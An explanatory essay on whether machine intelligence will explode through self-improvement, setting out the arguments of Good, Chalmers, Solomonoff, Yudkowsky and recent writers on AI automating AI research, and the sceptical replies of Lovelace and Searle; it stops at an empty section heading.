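# Whether machine intelligence will explode: the argument from self-improvement and the sceptical reply that computers are not getting smarter

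## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines become better than people at designing machines, and each new design takes less time than the last. I. J. Good, a British statistician, named the idea in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones and would leave human intelligence far behind. organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also includes his forecast that people would more likely than not build such a machine within the twentieth century.

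Bruce Sterling, an American science-fiction writer, flatly denied the intelligence explosion in Edge (2013): "It's just not happening. All the symptoms are absent." He wrote that hardware was not running out of control and that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. This was before today's language models existed, so the absence of symptoms he reported is weak evidence now. Other sceptics base their denial on what a computer is, regardless of how fast computers improve, so no new product affects their argument.

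The vocabulary is older than Good's paper. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and Good described the explosion in 1959 without yet using the name. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge then applied von Neumann's word to the explosion Good had described. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought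 von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, and reserved "the Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030. He added that the forecast might fail if engineers could not automate the design work behind faster hardware, in which case the performance curves would level off and the runaway would never begin. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates.

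### Three questions

The dispute usually conflates three questions: whether machine intelligence is rising, whether machines cause part of the rise, and whether the part they cause compounds, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. The questions are easy to confuse because a yes to any of them seems to support Good's conclusion.

Chess programs have become stronger without contributing to their own improvement. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted their ratings from the 1980s onwards and found an almost straight upward line lasting more than thirty years. (The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time.) The improvement came from faster chips built by engineers and better algorithms written by programmers. A program that plays strong chess cannot write a chess program, so its strength did not help the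 programmers design its successor.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, contributed to its own improvement. It used no human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten the world's best players. As it improved, it had stronger games to learn from. But it became better only at Go, not at designing networks or learning procedures. DeepMind's researchers had devised its learning procedure, and a better one would have to come from them too.

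Suppose an AI assistant takes over a fifth of a research team's work, so that the team finishes in four days what used to take five. Research now runs 25% faster. If next year's assistant takes over only the same fifth, research stays 25% faster than it would be without help, but it doesn't speed up further. The gain compounds only if the faster research produces a better assistant that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

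### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Much of the confusion about compounding comes from the word "exponential". Three kinds of growth can all start with a one-year doubling and then diverge.

| Kind of growth | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings take | A hundred doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months | 1,200 months |
| Super-exponential | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 | about 35 months | about 62 months |
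| Singular | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx, which means that the quantity x grows in proportion to its present size and always takes the same time to double. A bank deposit at fixed interest grows this way. In the super-exponential row, the nth doubling takes 12/n months. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the sum of the doubling times has no upper limit, so the quantity is enormous after a few years but still finite at every date.

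In the singular row, each wait is half the one before, so the sum 12 + 6 + 3 + … never passes 24 months. The equation is dx/dt = kx², which means that the growth rate is proportional to the square of the present size. Its solution, x = 1/(k(T − t)), becomes infinite at time T, here 24 months from the start. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so some shortage, such as of chips, energy or solvable problems, has to break the pattern first. A singular equation can therefore describe only the approach to T.

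Exponential growth alone is not an explosion. The absolute gains get larger, but each doubling takes as long as the last. Machines also need not contribute to it, since a research budget that grows by a fixed percentage each year could produce it. Writers on both sides blur this distinction. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, listed five assumptions he considered unsupported, the first being that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate. Settling whether Kelly is right about the rate would neither prove nor refute Good's conclusion, because the explosion Good described starts only once a machine surpasses people at design.

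Even a run of shrinking doubling times would not establish the cause, because investors can speed up a field by increasing their spending ever faster. The shape of a curve also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The chess ratings rose roughly linearly, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent rose roughly exponentially, because equal steps on the Elo scale multiply those odds by an equal factor. A lead of 100 points gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 200 points gives about 3.2 to 1.

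### What the parties mean by intelligence

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine by its performance, as one that does what clever people do far better than they do. Turing also judged machines by performance. Under his test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises it, a computer that passes for human in online chat should count as intelligent. Most tests that developers report today measure intelligence in this sense.

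Intelligence can also mean efficiency at learning new tasks, for which the AI researcher François Chollet has developed a formal measure. The chess program beats every human player, but it can't play an unfamiliar card game when given the rules, while a child would be playing badly within minutes. A machine's test scores could rise for years, through more practice on more tasks, without the machine learning new tasks any faster.

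The third meaning is understanding, which the philosopher John Searle made the centre of his objection. Searle (1990) argued in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* that a program merely manipulates symbols, whereas a brain attaches meaning to them. He accepted that machines can think, since humans are biological machines, and wrote that for all anyone knew a thinking machine made of silicon might be possible. But he denied that running a program is enough for thought. In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, he applied the point to superintelligent computers, writing that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

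In Searle's sense of intelligence, no test score can show that machines are becoming more intelligent, because a system that understands nothing can score well. New results therefore cannot refute his answer, but it is also hard to connect with Good's argument, which needs only a machine that does design work well. Hibbard (2014) made a similar reply about danger in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, arguing that the risk lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Searle granted that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying aircraft or winning at chess. His objection would bear on the explosion if good design work turned out to require understanding, a possibility Good took more seriously than many of his successors did. Good thought that builders of an artificial intelligence would have to represent meaning in some physical form, and he treated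 this as an engineering problem.

### What "getting smarter" describes

The systems now in dispute are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. At first the weights produce nonsense. To train the network, the developer uses software that repeatedly runs it on huge quantities of text and other data, compares its output with the data, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training, called fine-tuning, adapts the network to particular uses. The developer then releases the network with its weights fixed.

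After release, a model can still learn within its context window, the text it can consider at one time. If a user pastes in the rules of a new game, for example, the model may reply with sensible moves. But its weights do not change, so a new conversation starts without the rules unless someone supplies them again. Keep the Future Human, a website on AI policy, lists training, fine-tuning and the context window as the places where models learn. It notes that developers had not yet built "continual learning", which means continuing to learn from experience as people do, into large general-purpose models.

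The phrase "AI is getting smarter" describes a series of models. Scientific American gives an example from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. OpenAI's GPT-4 managed tasks of a few minutes, and in November 2025 METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI got this improvement by training new networks rather than by improving GPT-4 itself.

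Today, one AI model writes code and helps with experiments, and a company's staff use the results when they train the next model. Popular accounts of Good's idea instead describe a single machine rewriting itself into something cleverer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that the field had not reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". On his account, machines were already causing part of the rise, but he left open whether their contribution compounds.

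### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who works at OpenAI, proposed names for two versions of this loop in a November 2026 post on Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more track. Ball considers this the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. As far as he knows, this has never happened, even among humans, who pass on more knowledge to each generation but do not design better brains for their children.

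Ball applied the distinction to a new METR study of Anthropic. METR had concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Ball suspected that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following goals that managers set. He saw ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. He states that the views are his own, but his employer uses AI to build AI, and the post argues against banning that practice.

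The distinction is useful, but it sorts cases by who is in charge, not by how quickly progress compounds. Ball likens weak recursion to compounding growth and thinks it could bring a faster rise in AI capabilities over the following year or so than any before it, with people directing the work throughout. Strong recursion could also happen without an explosion, if an AI system developed its successor with no human help but each generation took longer than the last because the easy improvements had gone. Good's scenario requires both that the machine does the designing and that the time between designs shrinks.

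## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument takes up two sentences of his paper. He left one step unstated, which appears here as step 5.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
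5. Each machine that is better at design will produce a successor that is better again, by enough and soon enough for the process to continue.
6. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 is a definition, step 3 is hard to dispute, and step 4 follows from them. These three steps are conceptual and can be checked without an experiment, but steps 1 and 5 are empirical. On step 1, Good thought the builders would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. For step 5, he wrote only that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. This assumes that the improvement from one machine to the next is large enough and comes soon enough. Either assumption could be false even if the definitions are sound.

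Step 4 is also narrower than it looks, because Good compared the machine with "any man", one person at a time, but designing computers takes large teams. A machine could design computers better than the best engineer alive and still do worse than the company that built it, and it has to outperform the whole team before it can improve on itself.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument around three levels of ability. He called a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each of his three premises with the words "absent defeaters":

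1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

He considered these periods conservative. In 2010 he thought it would be surprising if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He set Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

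The second premise holds if people reach AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, which they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. The leading models of 2026 all come from machine learning, which supports the premise, provided that the method can reach human level at all. Simulating a brain is not extendible by itself, because a more accurate simulation only copies the same brain more closely.

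The third premise is Good's explosion. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same.

Chalmers accepted that the thesis might fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, although he thought it would be surprising if evolution had just reached it. More intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, which he considered perhaps the most serious obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability between people already lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs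 nothing of importance. This is weak support for the thesis, which is about gains that make the designers themselves more intelligent. The example shows that a little more ability can produce a much better product, but the computer did not make later designers any cleverer.

In the phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a decision by AI+ systems that building successors was not in their interest. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the capacity was missing. Without this restriction on what counts as a defeater, the argument would claim only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of will and deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention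 with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version needs only one ability that can be used to create systems with more of it, such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each better program can always write a proportionately better one, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will rise only as far as they correlate with programming. A machine's skill at making peace, for instance, might hardly improve.

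### Which series is real

The proportionality thesis is easiest to judge with numbers. The table shows three ways the gains could continue if the first machine has an ability of 1 and designs a successor that is 10% better.

| Gain in each generation | Ability after 10 generations | What happens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% … | 2.59 | Passes 100 in the 49th generation |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | Doubles after about 620 generations and keeps rising |
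| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | Never rises above about 1.21 |

In the top row the gains compound, so ten gains of 10% multiply the starting level by about 2.6. The bottom row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, in which each gain is half the one before. Every machine is still a better designer than its predecessor, but the total improvement never reaches 22%, however long the process continues. Good's first four steps are true in all three rows, but his conclusion needs something like the top row. The dispute is about which row describes real machines, and Chollet and the philosopher David Thorstad both deny that it is the top one.

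All three series begin with the same 10% gain, so we can't tell from the first generation whether an explosion will follow. The middle row also shows that "diminishing returns" is too vague to answer the question, because gains can diminish and still add up without limit, but too slowly for anyone to call the result an explosion.

Percentage gains also depend on the scale. If ability is measured on a logarithmic scale, the machines of the top row gain the same number of points each time, so their percentage gain shrinks from about 9.5% to 8.7% and then 8%. Chalmers conceded that a change of scale could make his argument fail on paper, so he limited it to scales that match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. He also noted that the thesis does not have to hold for ever. If superintelligence means a hundred times human ability, gains of 10% have to last for only 49 generations.

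Good's conclusion also depends on how long each generation takes. At ten years each, 49 generations would take almost five centuries. Chalmers therefore considered a "speed explosion" alongside the intelligence explosion. In his example, a machine needs two years of thinking to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The next design takes one calendar year and the one after it six months. At this rate, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and the 49th would have to do two years of thinking in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers agreed that physical laws rule out an endless series. He claimed only that speed and intelligence might go far beyond human levels before reaching physical limits.

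### Solomonoff's infinity point

The speed argument comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, assumed machines with roughly human ability in computer science, rather than superhuman intelligence. He asked what would happen once they were as numerous as human computer scientists. He estimated that there were several thousand such scientists at most, and used ten thousand machines in his calculation. The first machine would be expensive to train, but the next would be cheap because its owners could copy the first one's memory.

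At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that if machines doubled the number of computer scientists, the cost would halve every two years instead. Cheaper computing would then pay for more machines, which would bring the cost down faster still. He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. The amount of computing that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The first equation means that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second means that the percentage growth of x is proportional to the number of researchers, with the constant A (about 0.173) chosen so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Together they give:

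dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes this growth singular, meaning that the community becomes infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If one year's spending at constant prices would buy the equivalent of the human community (R = 1), that date is less than five years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Cutting the budget by 99% lengthens the wait less than fivefold because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

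Solomonoff did not believe growth would become infinite, and wrote that when infinities like this occur in science, the equations usually stop being valid as the infinity comes near. He expected growth by a factor of at least 100 before that happened. He estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and would cost 100 million dollars forty years later. By his estimate, a budget of ten million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in about 11 more years.

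Solomonoff's model repairs the gap in Good's step 4 by comparing a community of machines with the whole community of human researchers. It also makes the unstated step explicit, because its second equation has a fixed number of researchers double computing power per dollar every four years forever, so the thousandth doubling takes no more work than the first. Solomonoff admitted that for technologies not yet discovered he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

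### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had written about self-improving AI since the 1990s, took the central issue to be "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A machine can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Each of these allows more thinking, which the machine can invest again. Whether the process grows or fades depends on how much more thinking each investment yields.

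He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to k further neutrons. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. Doubling took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. So whether a process grows depends on the size of the return, and how fast it grows depends largely on the delay before the return arrives. Good had taken both for granted when he wrote "unquestionably".

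Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", where k is below 1, each further gain requires exponentially more work, so the return on work w is only the natural logarithm of w. Millions of artificial geniuses would then accomplish little more than one. For example, a million units of work yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and if the machine adds those to the original million, the yield rises only from 13.81551 to 13.81552.

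In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and it already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover. On this view, AI would join that economy gradually and raise its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

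Yudkowsky's case for the third outcome, the explosion, begins with human evolution. Our ancestors' brains do not seem to have needed exponentially more natural selection for each further gain in ability. He called his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and because it concerns natural selection, it is poor evidence about how hard engineers will find the next improvement. He also pointed out that humans have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computers in larger or faster brains. An AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much faster than human growth. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the steady growth of past economies that AI will grow steadily too, but it also means that we have no historical measurements of the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind. He proposed that each side write down its curve of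 returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

### AI that does the work of AI researchers

Early attempts to start the loop focused on single programs. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, a program of the 1950s, to improve its own methods. He also reported that Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, which did well in several fields, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. Today's programs still have similar limits. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed systems that criticise their own answers or rewrite the code around them, and found that most stop improving after a few rounds unless something outside the system checks the results. They argue that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of itself, and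 they see no evidence that current language models can.

The present argument for an explosion does not need such a program, only models that help a company to build their successors. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the loop in these terms: the company gives much of its research to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after that arrives sooner still. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The argument has four premises:

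1. AI systems will come to do all or nearly all of the work of AI researchers.
2. A company can run very many copies of these systems, each working faster than a person.
3. The extra labour will produce better AI systems sooner, even if computing power and data are scarce.
4. Each improvement will add enough to the next round of research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

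All four premises are empirical. Good could derive a machine's skill at design from his definition, whereas a company has to find out whether its model can do research. The copies in premise 2 turn one machine into a whole team, as they did for Solomonoff. This premise is already close to established, since a company can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, although its stock of chips limits how many copies it can run. Jack Clark of Anthropic defends premise 1 in *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI research will soon be automated from end to end. Premise 4 is the step that was left unstated in the older argument. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

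In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguished three possible feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods, which a company can use at once on the chips it already has. In the chip-design loop, AI systems design better chips, which a factory then has to manufacture. In the chip-production loop, they help to build more chips, and eventually the factories and equipment that make them. The delays differ greatly, since a company can try out a new training method within days but needs years to build a chip factory.

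The earlier writers had different loops in mind. Solomonoff's equations depend on the price of hardware. Vinge feared that engineers might never manage to automate hardware design, which would break the chip-design loop but leave the software loop intact. Yudkowsky's explosion begins with software and with buying or stealing access to existing machines, "without the need to build new chip factories first". The software loop is therefore the most likely source of a sudden explosion. But the stock of chips stays the same while that loop runs, so it depends on finding improvements that don't need ever larger experiments. The two hardware loops would relieve that shortage, but only as fast as factories could produce the new chips.

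Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how believers in a fast explosion expect the software loop to unfold. AI first becomes good enough at programming and research to automate its own development. Within months it produces artificial training data and practice environments, and finds a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a human does. It can then master other fields with little human data, and can transform the world less than a year after the start. Programming comes first because a computer can check whether code works, so a model can generate problems, discard the wrong answers and train on the rest. Most other work can't be checked this way, so much of the forecast depends on the efficient learning algorithm, which nobody has yet found.

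### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Early in 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, and considered 2027 plausible. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explained that AI's progress in mathematics had changed his mind. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Patel accepts that claim, and he expects AI to make similarly rapid progress in AI research.

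The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI systems were starting to automate proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that the models solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. He thinks the limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better. The models excel at patiently testing combinations of known ideas, which is therefore more useful to the company than to the mathematician.

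The AI researcher Sholto Douglas gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of its central mechanism, attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a text to one another. Douglas says someone could have put the pieces together two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that had read everything might have done it. But Douglas chose this example with hindsight, and it leaves out the many plausible combinations that would have failed.

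The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to testing those failures. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company has to train a model to find out whether a training method works, and methods that help a small model do not always help a large one. If experiments need scarce chips, a million artificial researchers may spend most of their time waiting. Patel's case supports premise 1 well but premises 3 and 4 much less, since the sudden success in mathematics shows how fast models can improve at a task but not how much their work at that task improves the next model.

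Patel (2026) replied to his critics eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who used AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that the models were still worse than people at almost everything, but said his argument did not require them to be generally useful. He expects systems that are unusually good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-6 (2026), and only then to produce systems as versatile as people. This would be roughly a sixfold acceleration, far above METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, for which Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3.

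Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before a system can improve a score, someone has to define a score that captures general ability and that the system can't raise by cheating. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as the error a model makes when it predicts text that its developers kept out of the training data, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks, as when the transformer, invented to translate between languages, turned out to generate images as well. Prediction error, however, takes little computation to measure but is an indirect sign of whether a model can do a job. The test with pre-1700 texts would be far more revealing, but it would give a researcher almost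 no guidance until a model came close to passing it.

Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of training data. Patel replied with a study he had paid for, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars or more in computing. In it, Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. He found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. Machine learning specialists do that work without expert knowledge of other fields, so an AI that could replace them could do it too. But the study covered only public datasets and pre-training, so it doesn't show how much the companies' later training depends on the knowledge of doctors, lawyers and other experts.

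## The case that computers are unintelligent by design

Patel and his critics disagree about how fast machine intelligence will grow. An older group of sceptics denies that computers have any intelligence to begin with. They name different qualities that computers lack, but they reason in roughly the same way, with the chosen quality in place of X:

1. Intelligence requires X.
2. Computers lack X because of what a computer is.
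3. Faster chips, more memory and more data do not supply X.
4. Therefore computers are not becoming more intelligent, however much their results improve.
5. Therefore nothing is there to explode.

This argument refutes Good only if computers really lack X and a machine would need X to design better machines. Computers have no childhood, for example, but it is far from obvious that a machine needs one to design chips.

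### Lovelace and the power to originate

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace gave the best-known early statement of the view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. It could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. She meant this as a warning against exaggerated hopes, and added that people who give up such hopes tend to become too dismissive.

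She did expect the engine to produce results nobody yet had. Her example was the moon's motion, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients. Different calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and disagreed even on the sign of 14. A machine could do this work without mistakes, as long as a person supplied the method.

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, but pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer. With enough memory and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have done so too with the right program.

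Another form of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, because his hasty calculations of what they would do were often wrong. He thought his critics assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from its earlier ones. This shows that people can fail to predict a simple program, but scrambling numbers is a poor example of originality.

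Turing's reply about learning is much better. He suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

Today's neural networks learn in roughly this way. Developers choose the network, the data and the training goal, but nobody writes the weights. No one at DeepMind played Go well enough to have ordered AlphaGo Zero's moves, so Lovelace's sentence, as written, is false of that system. People did choose the goal, as a defender of Lovelace could point out, but an explosion does not require machines to choose their own goals. It would begin if a machine succeeded in designing a better designer, even if people had told it to do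 so.

### Searle and meaning

Searle argued that computers lack meaning, and his best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the symbols the book prescribes, and passes back answers that a Chinese reader finds sensible. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle meant to show that digital computers could never understand language or think.

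Searle later reduced the argument to three axioms, which the essay *Understanding the Chinese Room* quotes. The axioms are that programs are formal, that minds have contents, and that syntax (rules for arranging symbols) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). The conclusion follows if the axioms are true. Many critics reject the third and say that the whole room, the man together with his book, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and would still not understand Chinese.

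Searle applied this to forecasts of runaway progress in April 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. Kurzweil expected the steady doubling of computing power to lead to machines far more intelligent than people. Searle granted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about what computers would be able to do, but replied that more power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

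Searle's main example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He thought the real contest was between Kasparov and IBM's engineers. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked twelve moves ahead, or as many as forty in some positions. It scored the final positions using about 8,000 factors and chose the move that led to the best score. A man who had never heard of chess could follow the same rules with meaningless symbols and win without knowing he was playing a game.

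In the same review he distinguished two senses of intelligence. In the psychological sense, he was more intelligent than his dog because he had mental processes that the dog lacked, while a pocket calculator had no intelligence. In the "observer-relative" sense, which depends on how people use a machine, he thought it legitimate to call a chess computer more intelligent than Kasparov "because it can produce better results". This concedes nearly everything Good's argument requires, because the argument depends only on results.

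Searle also compared a computer model of the brain to a computer model of the stomach, which could not digest a pizza. An artificial heart is different because it really pumps blood. The comparison is persuasive about consciousness if consciousness is a biological process like digestion, but it is much less persuasive about the ability to design things. A simulated chess player makes real moves, and a simulated engineer would produce drawings that a factory could use.

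In *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014), Ned O'Gorman doubted even the example of the heart. He asked whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror or grow stronger with exercise. If it can't, it duplicates some of a heart's powers but not others, as every artificial thing does. On this view, Good's argument depends on whether a machine duplicates the power to design.

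Searle also claimed, and repeated in a 2014 review, that the electrical changes inside a machine count as computation only because a conscious being can interpret them that way. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls this a quibble about words, because if a circuit could argue with us about whether it was intelligent, nobody would care what we called it. It finds a better question elsewhere in the review, which is how much of the brain's chemistry a machine would have to copy. Nobody knew the answer. A contributor to *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the review compared human thought with a spell-checking program on a laptop, and that the difference between those two does not show that no program could have psychological states.

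Neural networks did not change Searle's mind, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation that a network can. You On AI Field Guide's *John Searle* describes large language models as the Chinese room at scale. The linguist Emily Bender makes a related argument that text is only the form of language, so a system that learns from text alone cannot learn what the words refer to. Many current models also train on images and the results of running code, so "text alone" no longer describes them well.

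Someone who agrees with Searle could still argue that good design requires understanding, so machines without it will eventually get stuck. Each success by a machine makes this argument harder to maintain. If OpenAI's model really did solve a Millennium problem, either the model had some understanding or the proof didn't require any.

### Arguments from mathematics

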